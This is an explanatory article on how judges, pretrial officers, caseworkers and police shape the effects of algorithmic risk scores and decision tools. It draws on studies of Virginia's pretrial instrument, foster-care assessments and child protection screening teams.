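# How judges, caseworkers and police shape the effects of algorithmic decision tools

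## Frontline discretion and where algorithmic tools enter it

Algorithmic decision tools are computer programs that give public employees a score, recommendation, prediction or draft to use in deciding a case. Programmers write some as fixed rules and fit others statistically to records of past cases. Courts, child protection agencies, benefit offices and police forces all have such tools, but in most of these settings a frontline employee still makes the final decision. Researchers call these employees, who decide individual cases in contact with the people affected, street-level bureaucrats. How a tool affects a case depends a good deal on how they use it, and they had settled ways of deciding cases long before the tools were introduced.

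In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a teacher calls a child protection hotline to report that a seven-year-old has come to school three days in a row in the same clothes and without lunch. The caseworker has a few minutes for screening, which means deciding whether the agency will investigate the report ("screened in") or close it ("screened out"). The statute defines neglect as a failure to provide adequate food, clothing or supervision, but doesn't specify how many missed lunches count. The agency's records show two earlier reports about the family, both closed, and the teacher mentions that a grandmother has just moved in. Two competent caseworkers could decide differently without breaking a rule, and this freedom to choose between permitted decisions is called discretion.

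### Why staff end up making policy

Most later research on frontline work starts from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that frontline staff make policy as well as carry it out. Each has wide discretion over the people she deals with, and together their decisions determine how the agency behaves. If the caseworkers on the hotline close most reports about missed lunches, the county has a policy of not investigating them, even if no official adopted one.

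Lipsky thought that adding more rules could encourage this rather than prevent it. In most American welfare departments of the time, the regulations were encyclopedic and kept changing, so staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to pick among the rest. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law. Time was also short. Lipsky cites an observer of one court, which heard both felonies and misdemeanours, who found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Legal aid lawyers with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for only a dozen. People in this position cope by sorting cases into familiar types and treating each type in a set way, which at best is a fair form of mass processing and at worst becomes stereotyping and favouritism. Extra money relieves the pressure less than one would hope, because demand for public services tends to rise with supply.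 Lipsky points out that his argument depends on these conditions, and that lawyers with only four or five cases at a time would behave differently.

Lipsky's reasons for not removing discretion are mainly about the work itself. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions, and no officer can consult a manual in the middle of a hostile encounter. Others call for a response to a particular person. People want sentences to be equal, but they also want a judge to notice what is unusual about an offender. Lipsky adds that discretion keeps up workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2018) drew on eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States and likewise found the work more complicated and less governed by rules than it looks from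 outside. On the hotline, discretion lets the caseworker give weight to the grandmother, but the next caseworker may not, and the family will never learn why.

Dutch student grants show how widely officials' decisions can vary. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe officials who mostly knew their applicants and sometimes had to estimate the income of shopkeepers without proper accounts. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The student would presumably have kept the grant if the official had not seen the car.

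### From the official to the software

Computers slowly removed most of that variation. The Dutch grants office installed its first machines in the mid-1960s to store files and print decisions. Standard letters required standard categories, which in turn required standard questions, so automating each step forced the office to formalise the one before it. By the early 1980s, the official's role was largely limited to accepting or rejecting the decision the computer proposed. After a new act in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of office a screen-level bureaucracy. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy once applicants enter their own data and no employee handles routine cases.

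Bovens and Zouridis mainly argue that discretion survived this change but moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had to settle what a law's vague terms meant before any program could apply them. For instance, the designers of the student grant system built into the software a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court did not accept. A designer's misreading affects every applicant to whom the rule applies, not just one caseworker's clients. Bovens and Zouridis also worried about rigidity, since software that ignores special circumstances can be arbitrary even if it is perfectly impartial.

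The 2002 article limits its claim to large "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of formalised cases. It excludes judges, teachers and health workers, and leaves open whether policing would change in the same way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) explicitly makes no claims about the police, social work, schools or courts, although it notes some of the same trends there. Its own cases are highly automated agencies. In 2014 a computer decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications, and the tax authorities' computers decide about 90 percent of 11 million returns a year. Even in agencies like these, staff can retain some discretion. They handle the cases the software sets aside and, in legally complex fields, can still influence an outcome through the information they enter.

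More recent evidence loosely fits this caution. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviews 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. Staff had lost more discretion in employment services, where decisions were already highly standardised, and discretion had persisted most in policing. But the review includes only one study of policing and one of the courts, which is very little evidence for a comparison.

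### Novel cases and remaining doubts

People may remain involved in decisions partly because of how algorithms handle cases unlike any they have seen before. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, give an example from outside the public sector. Facebook prohibited nudity, but made an exception for breastfeeding after mothers protested in 2008. Its moderators then met pictures that the exception did not clearly cover, such as those where the baby was not actually eating or the child was much older. They had to work out what the rule was for and extend it before they could decide. An algorithm trained to detect nudity applies the boundary it learned from earlier pictures, sometimes with high confidence, and its developers can correct that boundary only after the decision. Collecting more data does not solve this, because a defendant in a bail hearing may have a combination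 of traits so rare that a dataset ten times larger would add only one similar case.

Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument is conceptual, with illustrations. It shows that a worker *can* revise a criterion in the middle of a case, but not how often this happens. A judge who disposes of a case in a minute has little chance to do so. Alkhatib and Bernstein also acknowledge that discretion can carry prejudice, so not every revision is an improvement. For example, judges might dismiss cases against white defendants more readily than cases against others.

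The argument also mainly addresses algorithms that decide alone, but in public agencies a person and a tool often work on the same case. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) address this gap with a theory from Michel Crozier, who studied French bureaucracies. Crozier found that strict rules governed the factories of a state-owned industrial monopoly but could not determine how repairs went when a machine broke down. Only the maintenance crew could repair the machines, which gave them power beyond their formal rank. Pääkkönen and colleagues similarly expect discretion to accumulate wherever uncertainty remains about how an algorithm operates and someone has to resolve it.

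In American criminal courts, it is uncertain how much weight a risk prediction deserves as evidence. Judges have the authority to interpret evidence, so they keep the discretion, and some ignore the predictions or openly criticise them. In Los Angeles, software ranked homeless people for housing based on their answers to a survey, and the ranking left no room for interpretation. The uncertainty was in how to record the answers, and discretion passed to the people who collected the data. Pääkkönen and colleagues took both cases from other researchers' fieldwork to illustrate the theory, so the cases do not test it. They do suggest looking for discretion at data entry as much as at the final decision when a tool is introduced.

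### What staff receive

A **risk score** is a number or category that estimates how likely a future event is. American courts often use risk scores in decisions about pretrial release, which means letting an accused person await trial outside jail, with or without conditions. A pretrial officer, employed by court services, interviews the defendant, completes the risk assessment and reports to the judge. The judge may read that the defendant has a high estimated chance of missing a court date, but the score doesn't determine how high a chance is too high. A policy rule can set that threshold and turn the score into a **recommendation**, an explicit proposed decision such as "release". The bail tools that Alkhatib and Bernstein discuss recommend a level for bail.

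Police forces receive other kinds of output, such as place predictions, face matches and drafted text. A place prediction marks areas where crime is likely, and Zouridis and colleagues observe that officers still do street-level work even where an algorithm decides where to send them. A face match pairs a face in an image with one in a database. Zouridis and colleagues give the example of a system with facial recognition that picks up anomalies in camera images, which an officer then investigates. Drafted text is the newest kind of output. Some American police departments use software that drafts an incident report from an officer's body-camera audio for the officer to correct and sign.

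Many tools only sort the queue of cases, without proposing decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, found that many of the registered systems help staff prioritise work. Analysts still choose whether to escalate a case or dismiss a flag, but the software has already influenced which cases get their attention.

What happens if the worker does nothing also matters. Putri and Syahrina use a scale, devised by Boos, on which a "preparing" system supplies information, a "suggesting" system needs a person's approval before anything happens, an "offloading" system goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, and a "superseding" system leaves no person in the decision. A busy caseworker who ignores a suggesting system has in effect declined its suggestion, whereas one who ignores an offloading system has let its decision stand.

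### Following and overriding

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whether or not anyone records it as a departure. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) gives the favourable account of overrides, which goes back to Lipsky. On this account, staff override the tool when their professional judgement identifies a case where doing so would meaningfully improve the outcome. They can do this well if they have private information, meaning facts about the case that the tool lacks. The grandmother in the hotline example counts as private information if the software has no field for her.

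Staff can rely on a tool too much or too little. Automation bias is following a tool's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Bovens and Zouridis report an early sign of it in research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found most errors where an expert system gave incomplete support, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis concluded from this that the halfway arrangement, with a person working at a screen, might be the worst of their three types of bureaucracy. It is also the type that most resembles a judge or caseworker using a score. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, disregarding a tool's output even where it would improve the decision. The same person can make both errors, following the tool mainly when it agrees with what she already believes (selective adherence). Rules on human oversight require that a person can understand,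 check and reverse an output, and they depend on staff to avoid these errors.

The override rate does not show whether staff rely on a tool too little or too much. Staff who override it often may be averse to it or may know their cases well, and those who rarely do may be complacent or may have a good tool.

### A worked example

Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 reports. Caseworkers form a view of each before they see the tool's recommendation, which is either "investigate" or "close". All the numbers are invented.

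| What happens | Reports (invented) |
|---|---|
| Worker and tool agree | 800 |
| They disagree and the worker keeps her own view | 160 |
| They disagree and the worker switches to the tool's | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The recommendation changes nothing in the 800 reports where both agree or in the 160 where it is overridden. The tool therefore changes at most 40 of the 1,000 decisions, or 4 percent, and fewer if a supervisor reverses some of the switches. This limit holds however accurate the tool is overall.

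The benefit depends on how many of the 40 switches were right. With only two possible decisions, one side of each disagreement is right and the other wrong. If the tool was right in 30 of the 40, the agency gains 30 correct decisions and loses 10, a net gain of 20, or 2 percent of all reports. At 20 right it gains nothing, and at 10 right it is worse off by 20. (This counts all errors alike. An agency that thinks a missed case of neglect far worse than a needless visit would have to weight them.)

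If the tool was right in 120 of the 200 disagreements, an agency that required its staff to always follow it would gain 120 correct decisions and lose 80, a net gain of 40. Caseworkers who switched to the tool's answer in only 40 cases, all of them cases where it was right, would achieve the same net gain. Those who switched in all 120 cases where it was right, and in no others, would gain three times as many correct decisions.

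Real agencies can seldom supply these figures. Where staff see the score first, there is no record of what they would have decided without it. Outcomes are also visible only for some decisions, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a caseworker closes a report, the agency may never learn what an investigator would have found at the house, and nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released.

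## How staff shape a score before anyone decides on it

In the worked example, the caseworker had no part in producing the tool's recommendation and could only accept or reject it. Real tools often depend on frontline staff for part of their input. Staff interview the person, decide what counts as a job or a drug habit, and type in the answers. Two offices with identical software can therefore give the same person different scores before a judge has seen the case.

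### From the jail interview to the judge

Virginia publishes detailed instructions for its pretrial tool. Under the manual, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2021), a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and looks up criminal and driving records. The officer then answers questions about eight risk factors, and the software adds up the points.

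| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current charge is a drug, theft or fraud felony | 3 |
| Already under active supervision, such as probation | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 2 |
| At least one adult conviction | 2 |
| History of drug abuse | 2 |
| Two or more failures to appear in court | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 |
| Unemployed at the time of arrest | 1 |

The total puts the defendant in one of six risk levels. A decision table called the Praxis then combines the level with the most serious current charge to produce a recommendation. These are its entries for two of the five charge categories:

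| Points | Risk level | Non-violent felony | Violent felony or firearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1 | Release, no supervision | Release, Level II supervision |
| 3–4 | 2 | Release, monitoring | Release, Level III supervision |
| 5–6 | 3 | Release, Level I supervision | Detain |
| 7–8 | 4 | Release, Level II supervision | Detain |
| 9–10 | 5 | Release, Level III supervision | Detain |
| 11–14 | 6 | Detain | Detain |

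Defendants under Level III supervision meet an officer every week, and those under Level I meet one once a month. Monitoring involves only record checks and reminders of court dates. The Praxis does not cover homicide and a few other charges. After seeing its recommendation, the officer enters a staff recommendation, adds any comments and prints a report for the court.

Six of the eight answers come mainly from court and police records, which have their own faults. The other two, on employment and drug history, depend much more on the interview and how the officer interprets it. Together these two are worth 3 of the 14 points, enough to move anyone below the top level up at least one.

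Suppose a man on probation, with one earlier conviction, is arrested on a felony firearm charge. He has 4 points, so the Praxis recommends release with weekly meetings. He works about 25 hours a week at odd jobs. If the officer decides this doesn't count as employment, the man gets a fifth point and the recommendation becomes detention. On a non-violent felony charge outside the drug, theft and fraud group, the same point would only move him from monitoring to monthly meetings.

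### Different answers to the same question

Officers disagree about cases like this one. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services. The first 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, many of them in places that had won grants to reduce jail populations. Riley then interviewed 48 people in Virginia, where every agency uses the same tool. Sixteen of them were public defenders. Staff from 22 of the state's 35 pretrial agencies took part. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions and two jails, shadowed officers and attended bail hearings.

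One Virginia officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, whether or not they paid tax on the income, because he thought the question was about how people structure their time. Another officer in the same agency told Riley that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. The manual sets the threshold at 20 hours of regular, consistent work, so the second officer's was stricter than the state's, although the manual leaves some room to argue about whether odd jobs count.

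Officers in different jurisdictions also assessed drug history differently. One looked for explicit evidence, such as a drug conviction, counselling or a positive test under supervision. Another relied entirely on conversation, and had learned to ask follow-up questions because "a while" might mean two or three years to her and three days to someone with an addiction. The 2021 manual is somewhat narrower than the wording Riley quotes, because it lists more than one drug conviction as an indication, rather than drug convictions in general. It still counts past drug treatment, however long ago it was.

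These officers were trying to answer the question, but another told Riley that when a defendant was on the cusp between the two recommendations, the officer would go back and change the employment and drug answers to see whether the result changed. Usually it didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate. Changing the answers often made no difference partly because, in three of the Praxis's five charge categories, a recommendation to detain begins only at 11 points.

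Jail staff can affect whether a defendant gets a score at all. In Virginia, correctional officers bring defendants to the interview, and a defendant who is not interviewed gets no score. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected correctional officers of falsely reporting that defendants had refused the interview, to save themselves the trouble of bringing them. According to one public defender, a note that the client was uncooperative then counts against him in court, although it has nothing to do with whether he would turn up for trial. One pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff and concluded that little could be done.

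Riley's evidence is largely what people said about their own work, so their admissions are fairly credible, but it doesn't show how common these practices are. An officer who admits adjusting answers near a cut-off may be unusual, or colleagues may do the same without admitting it.

### Overrides on and off the record

Virginia also lets officers disagree openly with the Praxis. When the staff recommendation differs from it, the officer enters a reason. A supervisor should approve each override individually, according to Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018). Agencies may override the Praxis in no more than 15 percent of cases. A limit like this makes sense if staff save their overrides for the cases where judgement helps most.

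The manual applies the limit to each agency, so colleagues who never override can offset an officer who often does. One officer Riley met believed that staff should never override an assessment, because the tool gives the best result when they administer it faithfully. Another, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, overrode so freely that the state questioned him, though it never sanctioned him.

Officers can also get around the limit. The report has a box for mitigating and aggravating considerations, and the manual gives the example of a defendant whose criminal record is 20 years old. An officer can agree with the Praxis in the field that counts towards the 85 percent, then write a paragraph in the box that encourages the judge to decide differently. Riley describes these narratives as a means of circumventing the rule. But the state designed the box for such narratives, and an outsider would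 find it hard to tell useful context from a disguised override. Riley also counts changed answers as overrides, even though the final recommendation then matches the tool's. An agency's official override rate can therefore be well below the rate at which its staff alter outcomes.

The officers' reasons for overriding were very different in kind. Several thought that people with drug addictions were safer in jail. One described a daily heroin user with no home, job, friends or family, and expected that such a person would soon be back in jail or dead if released. The Virginia tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, so this officer was using a wider idea of safety that included harm to the defendant. She might have been right about the danger even if the tool's estimates were accurate.

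When someone with no criminal record was charged with arson, the officer worried instead that the lack of history left too much unknown. The officer's recommendation was mild, release with a plan involving local community services. The case resembles the novel cases that Alkhatib and Bernstein thought people handle better than algorithms.

Other reasons had little to do with the defendant's risk. One officer did not recommend bond for people charged with sexual offences against children, even though many had no record, because of how a release would look. Another recommended against bond in rape cases so that nobody could blame the pretrial office for a later crime, and preferred to leave any override to the judge. But the judge may mistake the recommendation for a professional assessment of danger. One agency dealt with blame more openly by printing a disclaimer on every report that the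 recommendation was generated by the software and did not reflect anyone's opinion.

Riley sorts all this behaviour along four dimensions, which leave aside both the officer's motive and whether the defendant gains or loses.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | How far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour | Entering an override with a written reason is formal |
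| Traceability | Whether a record exists and leads back to an officer | Changing how closely one supervises a defendant, with no note in the system, leaves no trace |
| Observability | Who can see it happen | A judge reads the narrative in a report, but does not see the officer interpret an answer in jail |
| Enforceability | Whether it breaks an explicit rule | Requiring 30 hours of work breaks the 20-hour rule |

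The traceability example comes from the department's 2018 guidance, which lists three ways staff were handling changes in supervision. Some overwrote the old level, some mentioned the change only in case notes, and others recorded nothing. The department insisted on an entry in the correct field, because otherwise nobody could properly evaluate the supervision policy.

### Scoring from a central office

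Kentucky removes much of the variation in inputs by having staff in state-run call centres calculate the scores with the Public Safety Assessment, which needs no interview. It is easier to train and check people in one office than in dozens. However, the state's Supreme Court also directs pretrial officers to write investigative reports on defendants' finances, past conduct, drug and alcohol history and court attendance. These reports can therefore include a drug habit that would add two points to a defendant's score in Virginia. Riley found that they give officers considerable room to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

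Scores can still vary when the interview is dropped. In another state with the same tool, a pretrial manager told Riley that some counties received finished scores, others received the values of the risk factors, and others worked from raw data. The state agency had told counties to use the software's fields however made most sense to them. The tool also counts earlier violent convictions, so someone has to decide which offences in the local criminal code are violent.

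Virginia is now moving to the Public Safety Assessment. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025) reports that the state's agencies completed 42,270 investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, most of them with the older, interview-based tool. Three pilot agencies had switched by April 2024. They now assess nearly every eligible defendant, which they did not manage with the older tool, and the department expects the whole state to have switched by the end of 2028. In April 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026) replaced officers' duty to interview defendants with a duty to conduct a risk assessment, and the Assembly's bill text lists interviews among the optional services.

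This should end the argument over 20 and 30 hours, but it may also remove officers' chance to learn something the records lack. The new assessment and its accompanying table only suggest conditions once a judge has decided on release, and don't recommend whether to release or detain. Officers will then have no such recommendation to override, so the number of overrides will be an even poorer measure of their influence on that decision.

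### When the score sets a payment

Staff have more reason to adjust answers when money depends on the result. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year ethnography at a private, non-profit agency that provides child welfare services under contract to a Midwestern state. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the two researchers also drew on 20 interviews. Caseworkers there had to complete the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment for each foster child within 30 days of the child's arrival or move, and again every six months. They filled in its 104 items with information from the foster parents.

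The designers of CANS meant it as a structured way for professionals to discuss a child's needs. The state later attached an algorithm that uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and calculate the foster parents' pay. Foster parents receive more for a child with higher needs, so if a child settles down under good care, the next assessment is lower and their pay falls. One supervisor thought this punished the best foster parents.

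Caseworkers responded by changing the scores. Some wanted to keep a child in a stable home, because good foster homes were scarce and repeated moves harm children. Many thought the basic rate was too low. A supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child, demanded the same for the next, and pressed case managers to score accordingly. Staff also altered scores when the algorithm recommended a residential centre that was full, so that the paperwork would fit a home with space. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to do this without attracting attention.

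One child became severely depressed around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. CANS covers behaviour over the past 30 days and does not account for a predictable crisis, so staff raised the child's scores in advance.

Saxena and Guha chose staff with longer experience, so only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, who deal with families directly. Much of the evidence on pressure and gaming therefore comes from supervisors and consultants. Most participants valued another tool the agency used, which tracked how children and families were coping with trauma. Staff may have responded differently to the two tools partly because payments were based on CANS, but the agency had also invested heavily in training and supervision for the trauma tool.

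Homelessness services face a similar incentive with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), the survey behind the Los Angeles housing ranking that Pääkkönen and colleagues discussed. A higher score means greater vulnerability and moves a person closer to housing. While recording the answers, a worker might explain what a question means, or ask again when a client plays down an illness. This could help the client answer truthfully or coach them towards a higher score, and the completed form would not show which. Because housing is scarce, each person who moves up the ranking pushes someone else down.

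### Correction or manipulation

Saxena and Guha call the score changes "gamification" but think "repair work" describes them better, since caseworkers were trying to make a badly fitting algorithm serve their clients. Their view has considerable merit, because the staff who anticipated the holiday crisis knew something important that the form had no place for. Their edited score was probably a better guide to the care the child would need, but it was a false record of the child's previous month.

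A worker may be trying to answer the question or to obtain a particular result. The officer who accepted 20 hours of untaxed work as a job read the manual reasonably. The officer who tried out answers near a cut-off already knew what each would produce, so the facts alone probably didn't decide the choice. Exaggerating scores can do harm even when the worker means well. Saxena and Guha found that exaggerated scores sent children to services they didn't need, and that the data no longer reflected the children's real mental health. These scores can also hide that the basic payment is too low, which is the problem the caseworkers were trying to fix.

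When an officer openly overrides the tool, the judge can see that the two disagree, read the officer's reason and reject it. If the officer changes an answer instead, the judge receives a score that looks like independent evidence, and may count the same concern twice if the officer also writes a worried narrative. Open disagreement is therefore usually better where staff have that option. The caseworkers in the depressed child's case seem not to have had it, and a tight limit on overrides gives pretrial officers a reason to use less visible methods. Neither study measured whether the adjusted scores led to better outcomes, so the case for repairing scores this way rests on particular examples.

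### What a validation study can miss

Developers validate a risk tool by comparing scores with what people later did. For Virginia's tool, they could use only defendants who had been released at some point. Stanford Law School's *VPRAI Factsheet* (2019) notes that the developers' reports mentioned no specific errors in the data. In *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a table of validation studies, the professional association NAPSA lists the 2016 study of the tool as finding no racial or gender bias. Such findings describe the scores in the study's dataset, and they apply to a particular office only if its staff answer the tool's questions much as they were answered in that dataset.

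Suppose, using invented numbers, that under the 20-hour rule 20 percent of released defendants with 4 points miss court or are arrested again, as do 30 percent of those with 5 points. An office that requires 30 hours moves some of its 4-point defendants up to 5. If these people behave like others with 4 points, a score of 5 in that office now means a risk between 20 and 30 percent. If the office is small, the difference would hardly show in a statewide study. On violent felony and firearm charges, the mistake could even go undetected because the Praxis recommends detention at 5 points, and no one can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released (the selective labels problem).

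Researchers' data can also differ from the records officers see. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, which studies pretrial outcomes, found that about 30 percent of the defendants in its main 2022 group had criminal history in other states. It could not get those records from the FBI in time for its 2023 dataset. A pretrial investigation includes a national record check, so an officer may give two points for a conviction that is missing from the research data.

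Child welfare offers more direct evidence that structured answers can differ from what workers believe. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines 2,000 older cases from Washington State, comparing each caseworker's written notes with the same caseworker's scores on a risk assessment that more than 30 states have adopted. When the notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers scored that item as no risk in 31.5 percent of cases. When the notes described no risk from a child's inability to protect himself, they still scored at least moderate risk in 45 percent of cases. Some of these differences may be innocent, since workers could have written the notes at another time, or recorded past abuse in one place and present danger in the other.

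The study also found that a poor rating for parents' cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of a high overall risk rating. Caseworkers supplied both ratings, so part of this link may be one impression of the family recorded twice. An algorithm later trained on such data could rate families as dangerous because they get on badly with their caseworker.

An audit that only recalculates scores from the stored answers would find nothing wrong in these cases, because the arithmetic is correct. An auditor could detect the differences by having two officers score the same interview separately, or by checking whether one officer's defendants fall just below a cut-off unusually often. A cluster below the cut-off would show only that the officer's answers were unusual. Someone would still have to check whether those answers were wrong by comparing them with the defendants' actual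 jobs and drug histories.

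## How staff read a score and when they follow it

The child protection agency in Douglas County, Colorado, filmed meetings at which teams decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. The agency had told its teams to discuss each report and form a view before opening the score, so the transcripts show the teams' first opinions and whether the score changed them. Most agencies' records don't include those first opinions.

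### Twelve minutes on a report

The county was testing the score in a randomised trial, so only some teams could see it. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. Its developers started with 460 predictors from child welfare and public benefits records and used lasso regression, a statistical method that shrinks the weights of less useful predictors towards zero. The predictors did not include information from the new report or the parents' criminal records. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance.

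A team first spent about three minutes on the family's history with the agency and the courts, then four and a half reading the report and just under three discussing it. It was meant to look at the score only after that. The average report took 12 minutes in all, though some took one minute and others 40. This is far more time than Lipsky's court spent on most of its cases, so haste alone is unlikely to explain how the teams treated the score. Their difficulty usually came from ambiguous evidence. The person making the report often didn't know important details, or the parents were divorcing and the team couldn't tell whom to believe.

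Every caseworker had three hours of training, which explained that the score used historical data, left out the current report and did not require any particular decision. Some admitted they had not read the training materials, and some did not understand what the score meant.

### Welcome, useless and surprising scores

When the score matched the team's view, someone would say it sounded about right and the team would move on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a caseworker questioning such a score.

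Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed staff. One team, unsure whether a report justified an investigation, opened the score and found an 8. A caseworker said this roughly matched how the team already felt. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a third thought such scores were useless. The team had to either investigate or close the report, and a middling score didn't seem to support either choice.

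This reading is partly mistaken. An 8 meant a chance of removal below 5 percent, although on a scale from 1 to 20 it looks like only a modest lean towards safety. A chart beside the score showed these percentages, but the caseworkers in the transcripts discussed only the score. To use the percentages, a team would still have had to decide what chance of removal justified an investigation, and the researchers never saw a team try to do this.

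Caseworkers engaged most with scores that surprised them. Some teams made a game of guessing the score. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, but the score was 15. Someone asked whether the family had a history and heard that it was not too bad, and the caseworker stuck with 8.

Teams usually explained a surprise by finding fault with the tool, and their complaints were of three kinds:

- **Too much history.** One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the family's known problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.
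- **Too much weight on particular facts, especially alcohol.** In one report the parents had allegedly abused alcohol but had now been sober for two weeks. The team thought the tool had missed this and produced an inflated score.
- **Too little context.** Teams justified closing four reports by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents already had a referral to a counsellor. In a neglect case with another score of 19, a caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school that day.

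Some of these complaints were sound. The score left out the new report, so a team that took into account an injury described in it was using information the model lacked. Other complaints were guesses, because nobody in the room knew how much weight the model gave to alcohol. One caseworker guessed that a score was low because the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge. The model had no data on parents' criminal records, so it could not have used the charge.

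The complaints about history and context also apply to scores the team agrees with. A reassuring 2 leaves out yesterday's injury, just as an alarming 19 leaves out the grandmother who has just moved in. Teams raised these limits only when they disagreed with the score, so they were probably using the complaints in part to defend decisions they had already made. Those decisions may still have been right. The score predicts removal over two years, whereas the team has to judge whether this allegation needs an investigation now, and a family with a troubled past can be the subject of a trivial report. The study did not follow the children, so it does not show whether the teams were right about the families who scored 19.

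### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker went back to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out something worse. In the other, the team had meant to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker was no longer comfortable closing it, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open case to propose a single investigation. Both decisions shifted towards investigating, and the county's randomised trial found a slight shift in the same direction for high-risk cases.

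Two reports out of 207 is just under 1 percent. The share among teams that could see the score must have been higher, because the 207 include reports decided without it, but changes were still rare.

The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no clear link. Each extra point on the scale went with about a 2 percent fall in the odds of an investigation, with a margin of error from roughly a 9 percent fall to a 6 percent rise (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Eiermann and colleagues take this as confirming that the scores seldom made staff reconsider. The result is also a little odd, because even teams that never looked at the score should have investigated high-scoring families more often if they and the model were detecting the same danger. Perhaps the teams and the model were largely assessing different things. The sample is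 also too small to exclude a modest link of a few percent per point, which would add up over a 20-point scale.

Staff opened the score when the procedure required it and did not treat it as a threat to their authority. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the tool may have been too new to provoke resistance, or that caseworkers, who tend not to stay long in the job, have a weaker position to defend than judges. The recordings came from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew that researchers would watch them. The county has since updated the tool.

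### Ignoring, deferring and combining

Interviews can reveal motives that staff seldom mention in meetings. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States about three tools. She expected that some would ignore the tool (algorithm aversion), some would defer to it (automation bias) and some would combine it with their own judgment. She calls this third response "artificing", after Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means settling for a good-enough decision.

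Nine of the 13 people combined the tool with their own judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it; two people fell under more than one heading. Snow counted people as combining if they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, even if they rarely did so, so her result is compatible with decisions rarely changing in Douglas County. Five of the 13 were describing a tool they were not yet using in their work.

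Snow then compared the people who combined with those who ignored, and found five conditions that tended to separate them.

| Condition | People who combined | People who ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Could name many of its data sources and what it predicted | Often knew little about either |
| View of human judgment | Admitted that people miss things and have biases | Thought people better judges than the tool |
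| Value of the tool | Expected it to save time or catch something they had missed | Did not expect to miss it if it went |
| Chance to change it | Could suggest improvements | Felt that nobody acted on their complaints |
| Fit with expectations | Found that it mostly confirmed their own views | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

Some staff who ignored a tool misunderstood how it worked. They thought it relied on old, fixed data or could not use written case notes, but its data were regularly updated and both AI tools used notes. They also had reasonable grounds for distrust. One had visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died.

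Having a chance to change a tool seems to have affected whether staff used it, even where its faults were the same. Two practitioners had a system with out-of-date information. One had complained repeatedly without result, and ignored the system. The other was taking part in a pilot to improve the data. She used the system to pick out priority children, then gave partner organisations two weeks' notice to find current information before they met.

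The conditions are associations among 13 people, and for some the causation may run the other way. For example, a practitioner who has decided to ignore a tool has little reason to learn where its data come from. Training did not explain the difference either, because people with the same training on the same tool understood it very differently. Snow points out that the last condition is a poor reason to trust a tool, because it amounts to liking the tool for agreeing with you.

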